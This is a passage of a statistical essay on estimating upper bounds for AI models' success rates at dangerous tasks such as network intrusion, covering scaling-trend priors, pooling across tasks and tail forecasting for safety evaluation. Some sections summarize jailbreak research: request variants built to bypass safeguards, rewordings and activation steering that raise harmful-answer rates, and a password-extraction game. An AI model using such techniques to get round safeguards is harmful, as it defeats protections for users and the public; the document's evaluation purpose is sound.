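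The mismatch is worse because improvement has opposite effects in the two cases. A company that improves its engineering should produce more reliable safety systems, so an old record of reliability probably understates how good the next system will be. Improvements in AI training make a model more likely to succeed at a dangerous task, so earlier models' failures at that task overstate how safe the next model is.

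The premise is easier to defend for models that differ only by chance, such as several training runs with the same recipe and different random starting points. Zhao and colleagues also describe using their method for one product that runs in many similar plants, with each plant as a separate unit. The AI equivalent is testing one checkpoint on many similar networks. This is pooling across tasks, where the order of the units need not predict their success rates and there can be far more units.

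## Building a prior from scaling trends

A trend prior estimates how the success rate has risen with capability so far and extrapolates that trend to the new model. The predicted rate, with its uncertainty, becomes the prior for the new test. Discounting an earlier checkpoint's failures accounts for improvement only roughly.

### From earlier models to a prediction

The evaluator takes four steps:

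1. Give each earlier model k a position x_k on a capability scale. This could be its training compute (the number of calculations that went into training it), an index that merges many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks it can complete.
2. Fit the earlier models' results on the dangerous task as a straight line on the log-odds scale.
3. Put the new model on the same scale and predict its log-odds of success, with the full uncertainty of the prediction.
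4. Use that prediction as the prior, and update it with the new model's own attempts.

The second step has the form

s_k ~ Binomial(n_k, p_k)

logit(p_k) = α + βx_k + τe_k, with e_k ~ Normal(0, 1).

Here β is the rise in log-odds per unit of capability, and τ measures how far individual models scatter around the line. The evaluator should fit counts of successes, not percentages, because the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity. Fitting percentages requires replacing 0% with some small number, and choosing 0.1% instead of 1% moves that point by 2.3 units of log-odds. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports a similar problem with scores of 100% in a widely used capability index.

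In the third step, it is easy to make the spread too small. The scatter τ is only part of it. The line itself is uncertain, and more so the further the new model lies beyond the old ones. For an ordinary regression on K earlier models with residual scatter r, the predictive variance is

r² × [1 + 1/K + (x_new − x̄)² / Σ(x_k − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the earlier models' average position. With six models at equal steps and a new one a single step beyond the last, the predictive standard deviation is 1.37 times the scatter. Any uncertainty about the new model's own position comes on top.

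Training compute is useful for building a prior because a developer knows it before testing the model. But the same compute produces more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold per year, though the estimate ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which family of models is used for calibration. A line fitted to older models by compute alone will therefore tend to underestimate a newer model's capability, unless all the models share a training recipe.

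A merged index reflects better training methods as well as compute. The best known is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch also built a version for hacking tasks from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, described in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the aim is to estimate a success rate per attempt, the benchmarks in such an index need to be chosen carefully, because some of the fifteen scores are pass@8 or pass@16. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@16 of 56%.

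### Ability minus difficulty

The line in the second step treats the dangerous task in isolation. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, fits many models and many tasks together. For model i and task j,

logit(p_ij) = a_j(θ_i − d_j),

where θ_i is the model's ability, d_j is the task's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the ability is 1.5, the difficulty 4 and the slope 2, the log-odds are −5, a success rate of 0.67%.

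Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. They fix both with WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

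A model's ability is also an estimate, so an evaluator building a prior can draw abilities from a posterior instead of plugging in a single score. Epoch recently replaced its index's original method with a Bayesian one that can provide this kind of posterior. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainty. As an example of its output, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

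Task time horizons measure difficulty by how long a task takes people, so the scale doesn't depend on AI results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 3 hours and its 80% horizon is 36 minutes. The log-odds of success then fall by 0.86 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of task length. Extending that line to an intrusion that would take an expert 100 hours gives a success rate just under 5%. This calculation doesn't require any model to have succeeded at such a long task, but nobody has checked whether the line holds at that length.

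### A predicted log-odds of −5

Suppose the trend predicts that a new model's log-odds of success at a network intrusion are −5, with a standard deviation of 1. The prior's median is then a success rate of 0.67%, and its 95th percentile is −5 + 1.645 = −3.36 in log-odds, or a rate of 3.4%. This upper bound, available before the new model has made any attempts, is about a quarter of the 13.3% that twenty failures give under a uniform prior.

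The model then fails twenty times in a row. No simple formula gives the posterior, but the evaluator can multiply the bell curve by (1 − p)^20 at many closely spaced values and add up the results. The bound falls only from 3.4% to 2.5%, because twenty straight failures already had a probability of 83% under the prior. Without the trend, a frequentist evaluator would need 119 straight failures to reach 2.5%, so using the trend saves about a hundred attempts.

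If the standard deviation is 2, the prior's 95th percentile is about 15%, and the failures have more to rule out.

| Standard deviation of the prediction | 95% upper bound before testing | 95% upper bound after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 48% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 96% | 3.2% |

Doubling the spread makes the prior much more conservative but raises the final bound only from 2.5% to 3.7%. Beyond a standard deviation of about 3, widening the prior further lowers the bound, because a wider bell curve also moves weight to very low rates, where twenty failures can't remove it. In the limit, the curve becomes flat on the log-odds scale, which is the Haldane prior again. With a prediction centred on −5, no choice of spread gives a bound above about 3.8%.

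The prior's centre affects the bound more than its width does. Moving the centre from −5 to −4 in log-odds, which raises the median from 0.67% to 1.8%, gives a bound of 4.9% after twenty failures if the standard deviation stays at 1. An evaluator who worries that the trend is too low should therefore move the prediction up, because widening the prior symmetrically helps much less.

When there are few earlier models, the prior's tails also matter. Six models give only a rough estimate of the scatter around the fitted line, so the standard choice for the prediction is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. With the same centre of −5 and a scale of 1, the t distribution's 95th percentile is 5.4%, compared with 3.4% for the bell curve.

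The source of the spread also determines how much results on other tasks can help. For example, ten equally difficult intrusions might each have a prediction of −5, a standard deviation of 1, and twenty failures. If all the uncertainty is about the model's ability, the tasks share a single unknown, and the 200 failures lower the bound on every task to 1.0%. If it all comes from quirks of the individual tasks, the 180 failures on other tasks don't lower a task's bound, which stays at 2.5%. The successes of earlier models can help separate these two sources of uncertainty by showing whether models that beat the trend on one task also beat it on the others.

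### When every earlier model scored zero

All of this assumes that the earlier models succeeded sometimes. If none of them ever did, the results can't determine a slope. Suppose three earlier models, equally spaced on the capability scale, each failed twenty attempts, and the new model is one step further along. Two lines that fit these results are:

| | Earlier models' log-odds | Probability of all 60 failures | Prediction for the new model |
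|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | −7, −7, −7 | 95% | 0.09% |
| Steep line | −11, −8, −5 | 87% | 12% |

The failures favour the flat line by a factor of only 1.09, yet the two lines' predictions differ by a factor of 130. More attempts on the two weakest models would hardly help, since both lines predict very low success rates for them. Only testing the strongest earlier model could distinguish the lines in a reasonable number of attempts, because the steep line predicts an average of one success in 150 attempts for that model.

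Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models score well on them and most of the data therefore lie at this floor, where the curve is flat. That error is dangerous for an inability argument, because a task that seems harder than it is gets a prior that is too low. Their fit also includes a penalty on large parameter values. On a task that no model has ever done, a higher difficulty would always fit the data better, so the penalty would determine where the estimate stopped.

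Models often score zero on dangerous tasks. Epoch AI notes that every model except the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower. On CyScenarioBench, another set of end-to-end attacks, Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none of their runs, while Mythos Preview completed 29%. The weaker models' zeros gave no way to predict how steeply the success rate would rise.

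When no model has completed the full task, the evaluator can score partial progress instead. On AISI's simulated networks, the score is the number of attack steps a model completes. ExploitBench, a test of browser hacking, awards up to 16 points for progressively greater control over the browser. These scores rise long before the first complete success, so the evaluator can use them to estimate the slope of the scaling trend. The evaluator then has to assume how partial progress translates into complete success.

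That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80%, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 10.7%. The log-odds of a single step increase by 1.4, while those of the whole attack increase by 4.8. An evaluator who applied the single-step slope to the whole attack would have predicted a success rate of 0.4%, about 27 times too low. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and one very hard step could keep the attack's success rate near zero however much the others improve. Partial scores let evaluators test the prior at more points, but predicting success on the whole task from those scores still requires a judgment about the task.

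Forecasts about mathematics suggest that guesses about that link can be far off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, where AI already had many results, and problems that need new ideas, where it had none.

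### How well capability predicts success

General capability predicts performance fairly well away from the floor. Ho and colleagues compared the scores predicted by their single-number model with the actual scores. The average R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons, and got an R² of 0.85 when they checked it on the rest.

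Individual benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the merged index. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, where a high figure can easily arise by chance. SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. Evaluators who can choose between predictors therefore have good reason to prefer a merged index to any one benchmark.

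Even an R² of 0.85 leaves typical errors 39% as large as the overall spread between models. A good fit to benchmark scores is also weak evidence about how well the trend predicts rare successes. Predicting a score of 0.1% when the truth is 2% is an error of less than two percentage points, which hardly affects R², but it is an error of 3 on the log-odds scale.

Predictions get worse when the models are close in ability, as they usually are when a developer compares a new model with its immediate predecessors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, found a correlation of only 0.21 between 20 models' scores on chess puzzles and a merged estimate of their capability. Restricting any comparison to a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation, so chess may still be related to general capability. But a small lead on the merged estimate is a poor guide to which of two similar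 models will do better at a particular task.

Models also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Specialization can even reverse a ranking. Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A prior for a hacking task should use the index for that domain if there is one, and otherwise allow for the possibility that the model specializes in hacking.

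The index may also miss things that matter outside benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A prior based on the index might have been too high for these tasks. Overestimating a model's ability is the cautious error in an inability argument, but the prior can't be relied on to err that way for tasks like hacking, where a computer can check each attempt.

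### Departures from the trend

A trend prior can underestimate a new model in two ways. The model may be more capable overall than anyone expected at that date, or it may be better at the task than its overall capability suggests. Measuring the model on ordinary benchmarks before building the prior removes most of the first error but does little to reduce the second.

Claude Fable 5.2 is mainly a case of the first. It scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, against a previous record of 169, and Bogaart and colleagues report that this was higher than the trend in reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A prior built from release dates would therefore have been too low. A prior built from the measured score would have included the jump, so its spread would only have to cover the uncertainty in predicting task performance from the index. If the log-odds of success on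 a task rise by 0.3 per index point, a prior that underestimates the index score by five points will underestimate the log-odds by 1.5.

In an earlier example from Ho and colleagues, a line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived around that time. They chose that date to be as unfavourable to the forecast as possible. Using the full record, they estimate that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year around April 2024, so averaging over both periods would have given too shallow a slope.

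Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of scale matters. Epoch estimated that its hacking ability, mainly at turning known software flaws into working attacks, was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so an evaluator who used that checkpoint's benchmark scores for the released version would have placed it too low on the scale. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for model size and elapsed time, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was a break. If that is right, Mythos would have been less surprising under a prior based on compute than under one based on dates. AISI also saw a step up in a field where performance was already improving fast.

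Forecasts for whole benchmarks have mostly been too low. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, and it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames his habit of choosing a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also thought of progress in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Fitting the trend on the log-odds scale avoids this second mistake.

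Other forecasts were accurate or predicted faster progress than occurred. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and his estimate of a 6-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

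### How wide the spread would have had to be

Converting each miss into log-odds and dividing by 1.645 gives the smallest standard deviation that would have put the outcome at the 95th percentile of the prediction.

Converting a lead over trend into log-odds for Mythos requires a rate of progress on a task. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, or 0.35 units of log-odds a month. If success at a hacking task rose at the same rate, being 7 months ahead of trend would add about 2.5 units.

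| Departure | Size in log-odds | Smallest standard deviation to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% predicted, 53% a year early | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| An index score five points too low, at 0.3 per point | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 months ahead | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath: 32% predicted, 94% reached | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Mythos Preview, 13 months ahead (top of Epoch's interval) | 4.6 | 2.8 |

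A standard deviation of 1 would have covered only the two smallest errors in the table. A standard deviation of 2 would have covered Mythos at Epoch's central estimate and narrowly missed FrontierMath. These cases are in the table because they were surprises, so they exaggerate the typical error. Anyone setting a prior's spread should therefore score every past prediction of the same kind. But a benchmark averages over easy and hard problems, which flattens its curve, so the success rate on a single task can rise faster than any of these scores did.

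A standard deviation of about 2 therefore seems a sensible minimum for a trend that predicts the new model from its release date. An evaluator who has measured the new model on benchmarks in the same domain could justify a smaller one, provided that earlier models succeeded often enough to estimate the slope. If earlier models scored at the floor, there is no record of errors from which to set the spread.

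A wide prior would still not protect the final bound. Suppose the trend predicts log-odds of −5 and the new model is 7 months ahead of it, like Mythos. At the FrontierMath pace, the model's true success rate is 7.3%, and it has a 22% chance of failing all twenty attempts. If it does, the evaluator reports a bound of 2.5% with a prior standard deviation of 1, or 3.7% with a standard deviation of 2, both far below the true rate.

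Because the large misses were mostly upward, the evaluator could add the possibility of a jump to the prior. The prior might give an 80% chance to the original prediction and a 20% chance to a model about 7 months ahead, centred on −2.5 with the same standard deviation of 1. Twenty failures would cut the chance of a jump from 20% to 7.5% and give a bound of 3.7%, the same as with the wider bell curve, but here others can see the assumed chance of a jump and dispute it. Running more attempts guards against setting the bound too low better than either prior does, since a model with a 7.3% success rate would fail sixty times in a row only 1% of the time.

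## Checking whether pooling hides the few tasks a model can do

Pooling gives good estimates for typical tasks, but an attacker will look for outliers, which are tasks the model can do far more often than its results on similar tasks suggest. If pooling pulls the estimate for such a task towards the average, or if the test never included the task, the pooled bound can look safe even though the model has a dangerous skill. How serious this problem is depends mostly on whether the test recorded any successes.

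### When the outlier has some successes

Suppose an evaluator uses a Beta(0.5, 49.5) population, which has an average success rate of 1%, and the model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts at one task. The raw rate is 10%, but the posterior for that task is Beta(2.5, 67.5), with an average of 3.6% and a 95% upper bound of 7.8%. More attempts weaken this shrinkage toward the population average. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the raw rate is still 10%, but the posterior average is 8.2% and the upper bound is 11.2%.

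In this population, only about one task in 800 has a true success rate of 10% or more, so a model that succeeds twice in twenty attempts at a task has usually been lucky. The true rates of tasks with that result average 3.6%. But when a task's true rate is 10%, the upper bound is below that rate in 87% of tests.

Without shrinkage, luck would cause many false alarms. If a model has a 1% success rate on each of 100 tasks and makes 20 attempts at each, there is an 82% chance that it succeeds two or more times on at least one task, giving that task a raw success rate of at least 10%. *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* describes the same problem in medicine, where small groups of patients often produce extreme results that shrinkage dampens.

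*Ethical clinical trial design and differences in treatment effects* gives figures for a trial in three regions. When the treatment had no effect anywhere, borrowing between regions cut the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 1.3%. When it worked equally well everywhere, borrowing raised the chance of detecting the effect from 70% to 90%. The chance of detecting it in African participants still rose to 79% when the effect was somewhat weaker in the other regions. But the paper warns of "substantial risks" when the regions differ greatly, for example if the treatment works in only one of them, which is the situation of a model with one outlier task.

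So far the population has been fixed, but a hierarchical model also estimates the population, so a surprising result on one task can change that estimate. Suppose the evaluator starts with equal odds on two populations. One is Beta(1, 99), in which nearly every task has a success rate of a few percent or less. The other is Beta(0.1, 0.9), in which most tasks are close to impossible but the AI model solves about 8% of all tasks more than half the time. The AI model fails all twenty attempts on each of nine tasks, and the table shows what happens for different results on a tenth.

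| Successes in 20 attempts at the tenth task | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 49.5) fixed | Odds between the two candidate populations | Estimate using both candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 6.3 to 1 for Beta(1, 99) | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 10.6 to 1 for Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.1 to 1 for Beta(1, 99) | 4.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.5 to 1 for Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10.1% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 45 to 1 for Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 23.9% |
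| 10 | 15% | 1.2 million to 1 for Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 48% |

Pooling does not hide a task at which the model succeeds half the time, as long as the evaluator has allowed for an uneven population. The estimate is then 48%, compared with 15% under the fixed population. With only two successes, the estimate stays below 5%, because the even population can still explain them. An evaluator who sees two successes on a dangerous task should run more attempts of it before trusting any estimate.

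### When every attempt has failed

Arguments that a model can't do something usually rest on results like the first row of the table. A task fails all twenty attempts with probability 83% under Beta(1, 99) and 69% under Beta(0.1, 0.9). The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2 for one task and only about 6 for ten such tasks, which have 200 failures in total. The same 200 failures favoured Beta(1, 99) over Beta(1, 9) by 19,000 to 1, although Beta(1, 9) has the same 10% average as Beta(0.1, 0.9). The failures are strong evidence against a population in which many tasks have moderate success rates, but not against one in which a few tasks are easy and the rest nearly impossible.

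At 6 to 1 odds against it, the uneven population has a 14% posterior probability. This barely changes the bound on a tested task, which is 2.5%. For a new task from the same population, the 95% bound is 4.3%, but the 99% bound is 52%. There is a 7.6% chance that the model can solve at least one of the next ten tasks more than half the time. Under Beta(1, 99) alone, that chance is practically zero.

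A formula in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains why the tested and new tasks come out so differently. If P₀(p) is the distribution of success rates over all tasks, the distribution over tasks that are still unsolved after n attempts is

Pₙ(p) ∝ P₀(p) × (1 − p)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second factor removes the high rates, and only the shape of P₀ near zero matters. If P₀ behaves like p^(α − 1) there, the success rates of the unsolved tasks approach a Beta(α, n + 1) distribution. An evaluator can therefore bound the tested tasks fairly well without knowing how many easy tasks the population contains. But a new task has no record of failures, so its success rate comes from the whole of P₀, including the high rates that the test didn't observe.

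If the 200 failed attempts were spread over 200 tasks, one per task, they would count against Beta(0.1, 0.9) as heavily as against Beta(1, 9), but only because both have a higher average success rate than Beta(1, 99). Beta(0.01, 0.99) has the same 1% average as Beta(1, 99), but under it the model succeeds more than half the time on about one task in 140. One attempt per task can't distinguish these two populations, and twenty failures on each of ten tasks favour Beta(0.01, 0.99) by 4.4 to 1.

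### A limit that holds for any population

An evaluator can avoid guessing the population's shape by asking a simpler question: what share of tasks could have a success rate of at least r? Call that share q. A task from this share fails n attempts with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ, and any other task fails them with probability at most 1. A randomly chosen task therefore fails all n attempts with probability at most

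1 − q[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

For J tasks chosen independently, the probability that all of them fail every attempt is at most this number raised to the power J. Setting the result equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% frequentist upper bound on the share:

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/J)) / (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because a population in which a share q of the tasks have success rate r and the rest are impossible reaches it exactly. The table applies the formula to different ways of dividing 200 attempts among tasks, when every attempt fails.

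| Tasks × attempts at each | Largest share of tasks with a success rate of at least 10% | Largest share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 29% | 26% |
| 20 × 10 | 21% | 14% |
| 50 × 4 | 17% | 6.2% |
| 100 × 2 | 16% | 3.9% |
| 200 × 1 | 15% | 3.0% |

Testing ten tasks can't rule out that the model always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks in the population, because ten random draws include none of those tasks 5.6% of the time. More attempts at the same ten tasks would not change this. To show that fewer than 1% of tasks have a success rate of 10% or more, an evaluator needs at least 299 tasks, even with unlimited attempts at each, and 340 tasks with twenty attempts at each.

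The hierarchical model in the earlier example gave a 95% bound of 3.0% for a new task after ten tasks. Without an assumption about the shape of the population, it takes 59 tasks to show even that 95% of tasks have success rates below some value short of 100%. The difference comes from which populations the model allows, and a Bayesian model that allows different ones can be about as cautious as the frequentist limit. Suppose every task is either impossible or has a 10% success rate, and the prior on the share of possible tasks is uniform. After twenty failures on each of ten tasks, the 95% bound on that share is 27%, close to the 29% in the table.

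*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies a similar problem with coins. A bag contains mostly "light" coins and a small share α of "heavy" coins that land heads more often, and a player wants to find a heavy one with probability at least 1 − δ. The player has to examine at least (1 − δ)/α coins on average, however often each is flipped. If 1% of the coins are heavy and the player accepts a 5% chance of error, that minimum is 95 coins.

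The problem is much harder when heavy and light coins have similar rates. A player who doesn't know the rates or the share can need quadratically more data to detect that the bag contains two kinds of coin. A player who flips every coin the same small number of times also needs far more flips than one who drops unpromising coins early. These difficulties matter less when most tasks are impossible, because a single success then identifies an exception. The main difficulty is then finding enough tasks.

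New tasks are expensive to write, so trying each one only once is rarely the best plan. If writing a task costs as much as 100 attempts, an evaluator looking for tasks that the model solves 10% of the time will find the most for a given budget by attempting each task about 25 times.

#### Tasks are seldom random draws

The formula requires the tested tasks to be drawn at random from the tasks that matter, but nobody has a list of all possible network intrusions from which to draw ten. Evaluators usually choose tasks they can build, run safely and score automatically, whereas an attacker looks for whichever task is easiest for the model.

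A modest bias in how the test tasks are selected can invalidate the limit. With ten tasks and twenty attempts at each, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least 10% was at most 29%. If such tasks were half as likely as other tasks to enter the test, the limit rises to 46%. If they were a tenth as likely, it rises to 81%. If the evaluator instead searches for tasks that the model is likely to do, and so makes them twice as likely to enter the test, the limit falls to 17%. This is a good reason to search for such tasks, although the evaluator would need evidence from other models or tasks that the search works.

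### Learning a population from a few attempts per task

When some attempts succeed, the results contain more information about the population. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows how much an analyst can learn from many units with only a few trials each. In one example, someone flips each of many coins twice. About a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and the rest land once each way. The average rate of heads must be close to 50%. If the coins varied much, more would have landed the same way twice, so nearly all must be close to fair. Even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair, so shrinking its estimate from 100% to about 50% is clearly right.

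They also prove a limit on this kind of inference. They measure the error in an estimated population by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the estimated success rates have to move to match the true population. With t trials per unit, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some population, however many units there are. With twenty attempts at each task, this bound is 1.25 percentage points, which is larger than a 1% success rate.

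The reason, which Singh and Singh gave for language models, is that t attempts per task reveal only the first t moments of the population. In one possible population, the success rate p is 20% for 10% of tasks and zero for the rest. In another, the model always solves 0.22% of the tasks, solves 17.8% of them one time in ten, and can't do the rest. Both have the same average of p and the same average of p², so two attempts per task can't distinguish them, however many tasks are tested, even though only the second contains tasks the model always solves.

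*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that maximum likelihood is close to the best possible method. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t when t, the number of trials per unit, is small relative to the logarithm of the number of units.

Under these theorems, all-failure results can still be informative if there are enough tasks. If a model failed infinitely many random tasks, its average success rate would have to be zero, and so would its rate on practically every task. The 1/(4t) limit concerns populations of tasks that produce some successes. For ten tasks with no successes, the main obstacle is the small number of tasks.

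### What real populations look like

Data from easier tasks can show which population shapes are realistic. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined two sets of repeated attempts. In one, models from the Pythia family attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, leading AI systems received 159 harmful requests, each in many variants designed to get past their safeguards.

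The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over problems falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this slower decline occurs when the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), and they found such a concentration of very low rates in most of the data. Here b corresponds to the parameter a of a beta distribution, which most influences a bound when there are no successes. An evaluator could estimate a from related tasks with some successes instead of choosing it.

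The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, whose safeguards failed on every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no cluster of nearly impossible requests, so the distribution of difficulty can differ between models even on the same tasks.

An ordinary beta distribution did not fit these data well because it allows success rates up to 100%, and the highest rate in most of the data was far lower, such as 1% or 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore added a parameter for the highest possible rate. For an inability argument, this ceiling matters as much as the pile-up near zero, because a population with a ceiling of 10% can't contain a task that the model solves half the time.

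Without successes, the evaluator has little evidence about where the ceiling on success rates is. Dividing every rate in the Beta(0.1, 0.9) population by ten gives a population with the same lopsided shape but a ceiling of 10%. Ten tasks with twenty failures each favour the population with the 10% ceiling over the original by only 10 to 1, and over the even Beta(1, 99) population by 1.6 to 1.

Small changes to a task can also greatly change its success rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. They then had another model reword the questions without trying to defeat the safeguards, and some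 rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a capability test is just as sensitive to small changes, a run of failures at one version of a task is weak evidence about another version.

### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

When a population is fitted to all the results, ordinary tasks mostly determine its shape. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use only the extreme results in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to use tests on 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. For each request, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. In a capability test, tasks would replace requests, and each task's success rate would replace the elicitation probability.

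The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the score that one request in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach this form. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then reduces −ln p by a third, where p is the worst request's elicitation probability. The line predicts that p will be 0.2% for 10,000 requests and 1.7% for 100,000.

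Jones and colleagues compared this with a bell curve fitted to all the scores, which is close to what a hierarchical model would assume. The bell curve underestimated the worst request's probability 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The line fitted to the top ten underestimated it 34% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The gap was wider when they predicted how often a request would exceed a given probability. The bell curve's average error was then 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the line. This is good evidence that a population distribution can describe typical cases well and still miss the dangerous ones.

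Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful text, calculated directly from the model, which is above zero even when the model never produces that text in practice. Experiments that instead sampled 100 responses to each request sometimes had to increase this to 500 because fewer than ten requests had produced a harmful response. In a capability test with no successes, every estimated rate is zero, so there is no line to fit. The evaluator would need another continuous measure of how close the model came to succeeding, and it would be difficult to relate partial progress to complete success, as it is with trend priors.

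Angell and colleagues measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in ten thousand. The method suits behaviour that a model can produce but usually refuses to. It probably helps less when the model lacks the ability, because making a model more willing to attempt an intrusion doesn't give it the skill to succeed.

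#### When the test misses the dangerous kind of task

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Even when this is true, a small test may include no requests of a rare but dangerous kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example using a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would include none of them 87% of the time, but a deployment with 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time.

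The forecast's error has several parts. Random variation in the test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curve in the true tail can make it too high or too low. A kind of prompt missing from the test makes it too low, because the fitted line then describes only the other prompts. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common prompts can correct this last error.

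The forecast also failed on real user prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum used it to predict the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the prediction was too low for all eleven models they tested. In the password game, when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A capability test has a similar mismatch when its tasks are milder or more convenient than the ones attackers would choose.

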